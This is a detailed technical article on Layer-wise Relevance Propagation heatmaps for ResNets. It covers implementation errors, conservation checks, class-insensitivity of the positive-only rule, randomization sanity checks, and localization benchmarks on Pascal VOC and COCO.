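In torchvision's ResNets, the ReLUs and the addition save memory by writing their output over their input. A program that stores the input tensor without copying it may later read the output instead. For example, if the skip connection outputs 3 and the residual branch outputs −2, the addition replaces the −2 with their sum, 1. A program that reads this 1 as the residual branch's output then computes proportional shares of ¾ and ¼ instead of 3 and −2. A separate addition module that stacks the two outputs before summing them avoids this, because stacking makes a copy.

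An overwritten ReLU input matters less, because the ReLU changes only negative values, and under most rules those neurons receive no relevance anyway. But overwriting can stop a program from running. In the forum thread *LRP for ResNet returns weird heatmap*, a user had to turn off overwriting in the ReLUs of a ResNet-34 before the LRP code would work. The heatmaps were still inconsistent afterwards, probably because of another error that nobody in the thread found.

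Each bottleneck block uses a single ReLU module three times. If a program stores one input per module, only the input from the third call remains. This is harmless if the ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, because that rule needs no stored values, but it causes errors in programs that use the stored inputs to decide which neurons were active.

Hidden ReLUs can also cause incorrect merging. Zennit finds neighboring layers from the order in which the network's code defines its modules, so it cannot detect a ReLU function between a convolution and batch normalization. Suppose the convolution outputs −1, the ReLU sets this to 0 and normalization adds 3. The result should be 3, but after merging it is 2, because the shift now comes before the ReLU. Torchvision's ResNets don't have a ReLU in this position, but modified networks may.

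A smaller error comes from the constant ε that prevents division by zero in batch normalization. After merging, normalization should leave its input unchanged. According to Yolcu's pull request, Zennit used to leave ε in place, which with the usual value of 0.00001 divides every output by

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.00001} \approx 1.000005$$

The longest path through a ResNet-50 has 49 normalization layers, so a logit of 14 would typically change by no more than about 0.003. This change hardly affects the heatmap, but it is large enough to be mistaken for a merging error.

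Canonization can also leave the network changed after the heatmap is finished if the program undoes the changes in the wrong order. Suppose one canonizer changes a weight from 1 to 2 and another changes it from 2 to 6. If the program undoes the first change before the second, the weight goes back to 1 and then to 2, where it stays. Yolcu's code therefore undoes the changes in reverse order. Zennit's documentation also warns against saving the network's weights while a canonizer is active, because the file would contain the merged weights.

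Older versions of Zennit had other errors. According to Zennit's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 added the canonizer for the simpler blocks of ResNet-18, and version 0.4.5 corrected the positive-only rule for negative inputs, such as normalized pixels. Anyone who publishes heatmaps should therefore give the Zennit version used.

### Checking the implementation

The first check is to run several photographs through the network before canonization, while it is in effect and after undoing it, and compare all 1,000 logits. They should differ by no more than rounding error. Binder's code runs the original and rewritten networks on the same images but prints only the mean of the logits, which could match even if individual logits differ. A large difference while canonization is in effect points to incorrect merging or a network in training mode, and a difference after undoing it means the program did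 not restore the weights.

Equal logits show that the rewritten network computes the same function, but they don't test the backward pass. The second check is therefore to add up the relevance at each stage, from the logit to the pixels. In a ResNet-50, the best places to do this are between the bottleneck blocks, because inside a block the relevance is spread over two paths. If nothing else adds or removes relevance, a total that doubles at every block means that the additions have no rule for dividing relevance between the two paths.

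A total that differs from the logit isn't always an error:

- If LRP starts from one, the total should be compared with one.
- The epsilon rule absorbs some relevance.
- Biases absorb or add relevance, and merging moves the shifts of batch normalization into them.
- A neuron can be active only because of its bias. With contributions of −1 and −1 and a bias of 3, the positive-only rule has no input to which it can assign relevance.

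To test whether biases are causing a loss of relevance, users can have Zennit set them to zero during the backward pass. If the loss disappears, the biases were responsible. The resulting heatmap is not necessarily better, because under the epsilon rule, leaving out a large bias can reverse the sign of the total that a neuron's relevance is divided by.

Relevance can go to the wrong inputs and still add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't rule out errors. A stricter test runs LRP with the basic rule in every layer, the proportional split at the additions, and the logit as the start value. The relevance of each pixel value should then equal that value times the ordinary gradient, which PyTorch can compute without any LRP code. If the two heatmaps differ by more than small numerical errors, at least one layer or addition has the wrong rule.

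## Does the heatmap depend on the class and on the trained weights?

An LRP program can pass every arithmetic check and still give nearly the same heatmap for "dog" as for "cat". In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced this problem to the propagation rules themselves. They focused mainly on the positive-only rule but found the same tendency with α = 2 and β = −1.

### Why the starting class loses influence

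For a given image, a propagation rule amounts to one matrix per layer. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of neuron *j*'s relevance that goes to input *i*. LRP multiplies the starting relevances by all these matrices in turn:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\,R^{(n)}$$

Under the positive-only rule, no entry is negative, and without biases each column adds up to one.

A toy calculation shows what such a product does. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

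$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first input and 30% to the second, while the second neuron sends 40% and 60%. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevances for A | Relevances for B | Difference | Difference with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
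| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 | 0.0024 | 0.116 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.3. In the last column, half the relevance takes an unchanged skip connection at each layer, so the factor is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Skip connections slow the convergence but don't stop it. After 16 such layers, the difference would be about 0.001. These numbers are not measurements, and a real ResNet-50 has hundreds of channels per layer and different matrices for every photograph.

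Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Each column of the product is a positive mixture of the columns before it, so the columns lie in a cone that narrows with every multiplication. In the limit they all point in one direction, and the product has rank one:

$$Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^T$$

Any starting vector *v* then gives the same map *c*, multiplied by the number $\gamma^T v$. If every layer conserves relevance, this number depends only on the sum of the entries of *v*. The class can therefore change the strength and sign of the heatmap but not its pattern, and scaling the colors removes the difference in strength.

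The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. It also assumes infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated a finite chain of random matrices with the same channel counts as a VGG-16. The product of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. However, the simulation treated every convolution as 1×1, so it ignored positions in the image.

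Positions matter because a 1×1 convolution never moves relevance from one grid cell to another. Columns for different cells are orthogonal, so convergence happens only within each cell. The class can still determine how much relevance a cell receives, but it has less and less influence on how that relevance is divided among the channels. 3×3 convolutions mix neighboring cells. Relevance needs many of these layers to spread across a large grid, but the last group of blocks in a ResNet-50 has three, which together can carry relevance three cells in every direction on a 7×7 grid.

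### Measuring the convergence

To measure convergence directly, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a high layer with random vectors, propagated each one downwards, and computed the cosine similarity between the results at every lower layer. A similarity of 1 means that the starting vectors no longer affect the direction of the result. They tested a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, with 200 validation images and five random vectors per image.

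The similarity rose above 0.99 with the positive-only rule, and also with α = 2 and β = −1, although those matrices contain negative entries. Raising α to 5 and lowering β to −4 weakened the convergence on the VGG-16, but the heatmaps became noisier and the ResNet-50 still converged considerably. The basic rule did not converge, as expected, because it is equivalent to pixel value times gradient.

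DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those for a reference image, did not converge either. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance interact. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their view that the interaction is needed to preserve information about the class.

For convolutions, the cosine similarity compares the channels within one grid cell, and the published curves show the median over cells. A value of 0.99 therefore does not mean that whole heatmaps agree, because two classes could still differ in how much relevance each cell gets.

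The random-logit test compares whole heatmaps for the true class and a random class. In Sixt and colleagues' results, the similarities were very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. For one photograph, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" under the positive-only rule look identical. Sixt and colleagues report that the ResNet-50 results fall into the same two groups, but show them only in a plot.

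### Random-logit scores for ResNets and DenseNets

Pahde and colleagues published exact scores in 2022. With merged batch normalization, the similarities between classes were:

| Network | Positive-only, ImageNet | EpsilonPlus, ImageNet | α = 2 composite, ImageNet | Positive-only, VOC | EpsilonPlus, VOC | α = 2 composite, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
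| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The paper's tables list the positive-only setting as Excitation Backprop, an equivalent method. Merging makes little difference for the ResNet-50. Without it, the positive-only setting scored 0.95 on ImageNet and 0.96 on Pascal VOC, and the composites scored between 0.59 and 0.61.

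These results confirm that positive-only heatmaps hardly depend on the class, even in a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's score is lower than the VGG-16's, perhaps because skip connections slow the convergence. Another possible reason is that Zennit splits relevance proportionally at the additions, which can send negative relevance into the residual branch. The matrices then have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly.

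For the DenseNet-121, merging raised the positive-only score from 0.75 to 0.89 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.75 on Pascal VOC. Pahde and colleagues don't explain the difference, so we can't say in general whether merging makes a DenseNet's heatmaps more class-specific.

### Randomizing the weights

A heatmap should also change if the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing trained weights with random ones. The cascading version starts with the output layer and randomizes one more layer or block at each step until no trained weights remain, comparing the new heatmap with the original after every step. A second version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained.

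Randomizing the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, clearly changed the heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Those from Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, appeared not to change at all. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backprop heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomized, but in their corrected test the heatmaps still did not change when the output layer was randomized.

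Adebayo and colleagues tested pixel value times gradient, which is what LRP's basic rule computes, but not LRP itself. The result depended on how they compared the heatmaps. The rank correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. With absolute values, the heatmaps stayed similar, and a bird's outline remained visible after they had randomized several blocks.

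The pixel values explain much of this. If a pixel has a value of 2, gradients of 0.3 and −0.4 give it relevances of 0.6 and −0.8, which have opposite signs but are both large. A pixel with a value of zero gets no relevance from any gradient. Random weights can therefore scramble the signs while the image remains visible in the heatmap.

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on LRP. For VGG-16, positive-only heatmaps still had a similarity close to 1 with the originals after some convolutions were randomized. A random output layer can make the logit negative and reverse all the signs, so they also compared each heatmap with the inverted original and kept the higher score. They report the same grouping of methods for ResNet-50, again without exact values.

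### Is the randomization test fair?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, dispute what a poor score on the randomization test means. They found that LRP and Guided Backprop did worse than gradient methods on this test, but better on one that replaces the most relevant regions of a photograph with blurred copies. If the randomization test measured heatmap quality, the two rankings would probably agree more closely.

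Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. Two unrelated noise images have an SSIM near zero, so a method that produced a new random image for every network would get an almost perfect score without explaining anything. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the test.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomized, because the lower layers don't change. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random. When they randomized a VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while hats, faces and the outline of a fish kept their relevance.

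Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove a formula that shows this for a single neuron whose weights are random with a mean of zero. When one group of inputs has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, and the strong group raises the neuron's total, the weak group raises it by at least as much in only about 3% of cases. With 100 times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the figure rises to 25%. The proof does not extend to a whole network, for which they rely on examples.

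In their strongest example for ResNets, they randomized one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 logits before and after. The logits remained clearly correlated because the skip connection bypassed the random weights. In the LRP heatmaps, the part that came through the skip connection barely changed, while the part from the residual branch changed a great deal. Since the network's output had stayed similar, it was correct for the heatmap to stay similar too.

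This reply is convincing for a single random convolution but less so for a random output layer, where the logit for "water ouzel" becomes an arbitrary mixture of channels. Strong activations may still dominate that mixture, which would explain some similarity between heatmaps but not near-identical ones. The reply also doesn't explain the positive-only rule's score of 0.93 on the random-logit test, which changes no weights. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they recommend the randomization test only for checking whether it does, not for ranking methods that pass.

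*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the test meant to fix its problems. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the weights are random, instead of using similarity measures. The paper shares two of its four authors with the reply by Binder and colleagues, so it is not an independent verdict on the dispute.

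*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the repaired tests to Grad-CAM on three networks, including a ResNet-50. The scores were all zero or very small, and the paper concludes that the tests are unsuitable for Grad-CAM. It did not include LRP.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats the insensitivity as real. It argues that heatmaps from modified backpropagation represent the information a network takes from the image rather than a score for each input. If so, a positive-only heatmap could correctly show that a ResNet-50 used the bird's head without showing that the head favored "water ouzel" over another bird.

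### Using the epsilon rule near the output

The simplest remedy is to replace the positive-only rule in the final linear layer with the epsilon rule. In Pahde and colleagues' tests on the merged ResNet-50, this change alone lowered the similarity between classes from 0.93 to 0.60 on ImageNet and to 0.57 on Pascal VOC.

Sixt and colleagues had written, however, that such composites do not solve the problem in a ResNet-50. They point out that average pooling gives every cell of the 7×7 grid the same gradient and that the convolutions below it soon mix the cells. But LRP's basic rule multiplies this gradient by the activations, which differ from cell to cell.

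Take the earlier example of a linear layer with channels for dog faces, cat faces and fur, and suppose the last grid has only two cells, one on a dog and one on a cat. If the channels have activations of 4, 0 and 2 in the dog's cell and 0, 4 and 2 in the cat's, their means are again 2 and both logits are again 4. The cells receive:

| Class | Rule in the linear layer | Dog's cell | Cat's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
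| Dog | Epsilon, with a tiny ε | 5 | −1 |
| Cat | Epsilon, with a tiny ε | −1 | 5 |
| Dog | Positive-only | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Cat | Positive-only | 0.67 | 3.33 |

If the layers below converge only within each cell, these totals are preserved and the epsilon heatmaps have opposite signs on each animal. If the layers mix the two cells completely, only the overall total of 4 is preserved and the heatmaps for both classes are the same. The measured similarity of about 0.6 suggests that a real ResNet-50 is far from mixing them completely.

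However, the composite does not restore class-specific detail within a region. In their VGG-16 tests, Sixt and colleagues observed that randomizing the weights changed the composite's heatmaps mainly by making whole areas stronger or weaker, while the fine structure stayed the same. An EpsilonPlus heatmap can thus show that the dog supports "dog" and the cat does not, but the finer pattern of ears and fur may look much the same for every class. The random-logit scores do not separate differences in the strength of whole areas from differences in fine detail.

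Setting α = 2 and β = −1 in the convolutions adds negative relevance there too, but gives the ResNet-50 no clear advantage on this test (scores of 0.61 and 0.62).

### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, proposed, subtracts one heatmap from another. In the version that Sixt and colleagues describe, the first heatmap starts from the logit of the class in question and the second from all the other logits:

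$$R = \max\big(0,\; n(R_{c}) - n(R_{\text{others}})\big)$$

where *n* divides a heatmap by its sum. If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes, the positive-only totals in the table become 0.83 and 0.17 for "dog" and 0.17 and 0.83 for "cat". Subtracting them leaves 0.67 on the dog and −0.67 on the cat, which the maximum sets to zero. Evidence that both classes share, such as fur, cancels out.

*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), which describes the method from its developers' side, reports that contrastive LRP gives better explanations than plain LRP in visual and quantitative comparisons. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not change the convergence itself. In the toy calculation without skip connections, the two classes differ by only 0.0024 after five layers. Subtracting them and scaling the result to its maximum would make this small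 difference appear deep red. The heatmap would look as strong as one based on a large difference, so it helps to report the size of the difference before scaling.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop makes a similar correction inside the final linear layer. It subtracts the shares that the negative contributions would receive if their signs were flipped. For "dog", the three channels in the example then get 0.67, −1 and 0.33 instead of 0.67, 0 and 0.33. Sixt and colleagues agree that this increases class sensitivity but warn that more fully connected layers below the final one would remove the increase. A ResNet-50 has no such layers, though its convolutions can still weaken the effect.

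### Starting from a difference between logits

One can also ask why the network prefers one particular class to another and explain the difference between their logits. This suits a softmax classifier, because the difference determines the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

With the basic rule in the linear layer, channel *k* receives

$$R_k = a_k\,(w_{ka} - w_{kb})$$

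where $a_k$ is its mean activation. In the example, "dog" minus "cat" gives the three channels 6, −6 and 0, so fur drops out completely.

To get this result, LRP has to start from the logit $z_a$ at one class and from $-z_b$ at the other. Starting from 1 and −1 divides each class's contributions by its own logit. If the logits are 14 and 2 and fur contributes 2 to each, fur receives 2/14 − 2/2 = −0.86 instead of zero, which makes it look like strong evidence for the second class. Merging the two outputs into a single neuron doesn't work when the logits are equal, because that neuron's total is zero and the basic rule would have to divide by it.

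For a given image, LRP is linear in its starting values, so the result is the same as subtracting the second class's heatmap from the first. It adds no information to the two separate heatmaps, and if they are nearly identical, the difference is again small. Neither Sixt and colleagues nor Pahde and colleagues measured how well these starting values work on a ResNet-50. The random-logit test would need adapting to do so, because swapping the two classes reverses every sign but leaves the pattern unchanged.

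## What do the heatmaps show on images with several labeled objects?

If a photograph shows a person and a dog, a class-specific method should give a different heatmap for each, and researchers can check this using outlines drawn around both objects. Pascal VOC (Visual Object Classes) and COCO (Common Objects in Context) contain many such photographs. Pascal VOC covers 20 categories, such as person, dog, horse and bottle, and COCO covers 80, often in more crowded scenes. Researchers built both datasets for object detection, which means finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around it.

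To train a multi-label classifier on these datasets, one ignores the boxes and keeps only the list of categories in each photograph. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which has a separate yes-or-no term for every category. If $t_c$ is 1 for a category in the photograph and 0 for any other, $z_c$ is its logit and σ is the sigmoid, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\,t_c \log \sigma(z_c) + (1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(z_c))\,\big]$$

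For a VOC photograph of a person and a dog, two of the targets are 1 and the other 18 are 0. The network never receives the boxes or masks during training, so they can be used to check its heatmaps.

### One heatmap per class

LRP makes one heatmap for each class by starting from that class's logit. Suppose a photograph shows two people and a dog, and its parts contribute the following amounts to three logits. The second column gives the number of cells each part covers on the last 7×7 grid.

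| Part | Cells | "Person" | "Dog" | "Horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large person | 12 | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Small person | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Dog | 8 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Background | 27 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Constant of the linear layer | | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Logit | | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The sigmoid turns these logits into probabilities of 88%, 73% and 12%. If LRP starts from the logit and uses the epsilon rule with a tiny ε in the linear layer, each part receives exactly its contribution to that logit. The "person" heatmap shows both people in red and the dog in light blue, and the "dog" heatmap reverses these colors.

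The large person contributes six times as much as the small one, but both contribute 0.25 per cell, so they appear in the same shade of red. The color shows relevance per pixel, so comparing whole objects requires adding up the relevance inside each outline.

In real photographs, a small object may also activate its channels more weakly, so it may look paler in the heatmap than a large one. Its position is also less certain, because a bottle, for example, can share a grid cell with the hand holding it. The linear layer can still give the bottle's channels positive relevance and the person's channels negative relevance. But the convolutions below tend to lose class differences within a cell, so the final "bottle" heatmap may mark the hand too.

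The "horse" heatmap isn't blank even though the image contains no horse. The dog shares some features with a horse, so it adds 0.8 to the "horse" logit, or 0.1 per cell, compared with 0.3 per cell in the "dog" heatmap. Because each heatmap is scaled by its largest value, the dog is equally red in both. The "horse" heatmap is even more misleading when propagation starts from one instead of the logit. This divides the relevance by the logit of −2, which reverses the signs. The large person then gets 0.3 and the dog −0.4, so the people appear to be the evidence for a horse.

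A VOC photograph with two labels has 18 absent classes, so negative logits are a far more common problem on VOC than on ImageNet, where people usually explain the highest-scoring class. Printing the class probability next to each heatmap prevents most misreadings.

A separate heatmap for each class is also better than a combined one. Starting from "person" and "dog" together adds their heatmaps, so the dog's relevance of −0.8 for "person" and 2.4 for "dog" becomes 1.6, which hides that the dog counted against "person".

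### Two objects in published heatmaps

The positive-only rule can't produce blue regions, so the second object either disappears or stays red. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) use an equivalent method in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They show the problem on a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, using a GoogleNet trained on ImageNet. The heatmap for "elephant" still highlights the zebra. The contrastive version, which subtracts the heatmap for "non-elephant", concentrates on the elephant.

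Another of their photographs shows a man, a woman and a boy. The classifier had learned about 18,000 tags from loosely labeled web images, so several tags could apply to the same people. The heatmap for "couple" marks the two adults, whereas the one for "father" falls mostly on the child. The "father" heatmap may well be correct, because a man next to a child is more likely to be tagged "father" than a man alone. It would still count as a failure if it were scored against a box around the man.

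Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, show how explaining a ResNet-50's output can go wrong on a photograph of a person and a dog. Most of the activation in the middle layers lies on the dog, whichever class is being explained. To explain "person", they subtract a map for "dog" from a map for "person" at the last convolutional layer, which makes the dog's region negative. But when they propagate the result down to the pixels, the strongest negative relevance ends up in irrelevant places such as the corners.

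This happens because a cell can be negative overall while some of its channels are positive. Suppose a cell on the dog has a relevance of 3 in one channel and −4 in another. Its total of −1 appears blue on a map of that layer, but LRP passes each channel's relevance down separately. If the first channel responds to inputs on the dog's head and the second to inputs beside the head, the final heatmap shows a red head next to a blue background.

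Nam and colleagues address this by deleting every channel whose sign differs from the cell's total. In this example, that leaves −4, so the dog turns clearly blue. The objects become easier to tell apart, but a cell's value no longer equals its contribution to the difference between the two maps.

The same paper describes a ResNet-50 that assigned two classes to a single object because different features supported each class. The heatmaps for the two classes then mark the same place. Overlapping red regions can therefore come from an ambiguous object as well as from a propagation rule that ignores the class.

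Nam and colleagues write that LRP heatmaps for different classes have slightly different values but look the same. This description fits heatmaps made with the positive-only rule, but it is too strong for composites that use the epsilon rule in the linear layer. In the random-logit test, the heatmaps from those composites differ much more between VOC classes.

### What blue on the other object means

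In an EpsilonPlus heatmap for "person", blue on a dog normally means that the dog activated channels with negative weights for "person", though additions in the skip connections can also reverse signs.

A dog can appear blue in the heatmap even if the network did not recognize it as a dog. The negative weights could belong to channels for fur or four legs, which would also respond to a sheep. Checking whether the network detected the dog requires looking at the "dog" logit.

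If the dog has a relevance of −0.8 for the "person" logit, erasing the dog would not necessarily raise that logit by 0.8. Whatever replaced the dog would also contribute to the logit, and the change could switch on or off neurons that respond to other parts of the image.

A multi-label classifier can assign both labels to an image, so there is no general reason to expect the other object to be blue. Nam and colleagues point out that training in this setting doesn't make the objects in a picture compete. If most of the horses in the training photographs have riders, horse features could get positive weights for "person". The horse would then correctly appear red in the "person" heatmap.

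The meaning of blue also depends on the method, even where the pictures use identical colors:

| Method | Typical meaning of a blue region |
|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | It activated channels that lowered this logit |
| Contrastive LRP, if negative values remain | It received a larger share in the heatmap for the other classes |
| Relative sectional propagation | It supported another predicted class, or had little influence |
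| Relative attributing propagation | It had little influence on the logit |

*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) ranks neurons by the size of their influence, whether positive or negative. It then subtracts the same amount from the relevance of every active neuron, so neurons with little influence end up with negative relevance. The resulting heatmaps separate objects cleanly from backgrounds, but a blue background indicates low influence rather than evidence against the class. Relative sectional propagation, the 2020 method, includes a similar subtraction.

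The 2019 paper also shows why blue can appear on the object that the heatmap is meant to explain. Nam, Gur and colleagues propagated only the positive contributions for a photograph of a dog, then only the negative ones, and both heatmaps concentrated on the dog. Strongly activated neurons make large positive or negative contributions, depending on the weights that multiply their activations. With α = 2 and β = −1, the two parts largely cancel and leave small red and blue patches side by side. A blue patch on the dog's ear in this kind of "dog" heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the ear counted against "dog".

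### Localization on Pascal VOC 2012

For their 2022 tests, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on the 5,717 training photographs of Pascal VOC 2012, using binary cross-entropy and a lower learning rate for the pretrained layers. Of the 5,823 validation photographs, they used the 1,449 that have segmentation masks as well as bounding boxes.

The results for the ResNet-50, before and after merging batch normalization into the convolutions, were:

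| Rules | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | AOPC | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | 0.35 → 0.39 | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| α = 2, epsilon in the linear layer | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| Positive-only everywhere | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.55 → 0.63 |

Merging raised mass accuracy by three or four points with the two composites but left rank accuracy unchanged, much as it did on ImageNet. Merging improved both measures only in the positive-only setting.

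A mass accuracy of 0.39 may be better than it sounds, because a uniform map would score only the share of the picture that the masks cover. Nyiri and Gibaru give the same warning about mask size for their own results. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph, 97% of the most relevant pixels in the ResNet-50 heatmap lay inside the object's mask.

Pahde and colleagues don't report the average share of the picture that the masks cover, but other results allow a rough estimate. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' tests on VOC 2007, a uniform map put 32% of its relevance inside the boxes. Masks cover less than boxes because they follow an object's outline. If we assume that objects are similar in size in the two editions of VOC and fill about 60% of their boxes, the masks cover around 19% of the picture, and the heatmap's score of 0.39 is about twice that of a uniform map. If objects fill 80%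 of their boxes, the masks cover 26%, and the heatmap's score is only one and a half times as high.

The estimate also assumes that each mask covers the objects of one class. Pahde and colleagues don't say how they handled photographs with several labels. If a mask included every labeled object, it would cover more of the picture, and the score wouldn't measure whether a heatmap highlighted the right class. Anyone who repeats the experiment can settle both questions by publishing the score of a uniform map next to the others.

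For the DenseNets, merging had larger effects:

| Network and rules | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, EpsilonPlus | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.18 → 0.24 |
| DenseNet-121, α = 2 composite | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| DenseNet-121, positive-only | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.11 → 0.25 |
| DenseNet-161, EpsilonPlus | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.22 |
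| DenseNet-161, α = 2 composite | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-161, positive-only | 0.11 → 0.35 | 0.17 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.23 |

Before merging, the positive-only heatmaps of the DenseNet-161 had a mass accuracy of 0.11, which is worse than a uniform map by the estimate above. After merging, both DenseNets scored about as well as the ResNet-50, and the choice of network mattered less.

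The positive-only rule then had the highest rank accuracy on both DenseNets, even though its heatmaps depend less on the class than those of the composites. This may be because Kohlbrenner and colleagues' VOC photographs averaged only about 1.5 labeled classes each. Many contain only one, and for those a heatmap that marks every object in view scores very well.

An average over all photographs therefore mainly tests whether relevance falls on objects rather than backgrounds. A stricter test would use only photographs with at least two classes and add up each heatmap's relevance inside each class's mask. In the invented photograph, the "person" heatmap has a total relevance of 3.5 on the people and −0.8 on the dog, while the "dog" heatmap has −0.7 on the people and 2.4 on the dog. A method that ignored the class would divide relevance between the people and the dog in the same proportions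 in both heatmaps.

With EpsilonPlus, the merged ResNet-50's average sensitivity, a stability score, was 0.18 on ImageNet but 0.46 on Pascal VOC. With the positive-only rule, it was 0.17 on both, so a general difference between the datasets probably doesn't explain the gap.

One possible cause is a logit close to zero. If LRP starts from a relevance of 1, the epsilon rule in the linear layer divides by the logit. A disturbance that moves the logit from 0.1 to −0.1 then reverses the whole heatmap, though the probability only falls from 52% to 48%. The positive-only rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions, which doesn't change sign. Pahde and colleagues don't discuss the difference. Starting LRP from the logit instead would show whether this explanation is right.

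### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the most relevant pixel in the heatmap. The heatmap counts as a hit if this pixel lies on an object of the class in question, and as a miss otherwise. The score is the percentage of hits, which researchers typically compute for each category and then average.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, released TorchRay, a software library that offers networks trained on VOC 2007 and COCO 2014. Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, used its ResNet-50s to compare several methods. They report scores for all the labels in a photograph and for only those that the network predicted, because a heatmap for a label that the network missed may have no reason to mark the object. They also report a subset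 of difficult cases, in which the object is small and shares the picture with another category. The percentages of hits were:

| Method | VOC, all labels | VOC, predicted labels | VOC, difficult, all labels | COCO, all labels | COCO, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop | 78.5 | 86.4 | 62.3 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.7 | 94.5 | 74.1 | 53.6 | 67.1 |
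| Contrastive LRP | 85.2 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 95.3 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 |
| Gradient hedging | 89.7 | 96.1 | 79.7 | 57.8 | 70.8 |

Subtracting the evidence for other classes raised the score of Excitation Backprop by 7.2 points on all VOC labels and by 11.8 points on the difficult ones, where confusion was most likely. One would expect this pattern if the positive-only rule often puts the heatmap's strongest pixel on the wrong object.

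Nam and Lee left ordinary LRP out of the table, saying it doesn't distinguish classes. The table does include Excitation Backprop, which is in effect the positive-only version of LRP. It doesn't include the composites, so it can't show how EpsilonPlus would do. In principle, EpsilonPlus's negative relevance for competing features could help in the same way as the contrastive methods.

On the ResNet-50, gradient hedging performs about as well as Grad-CAM, although Nam and Lee, who developed it, describe its performance as substantially superior. Grad-CAM is ahead on VOC when all labels count and slightly behind on COCO. The advantage of gradient hedging is that it highlights a much smaller area, with about 19% of its pixels positive in these tests, compared with 65% or more for Grad-CAM.

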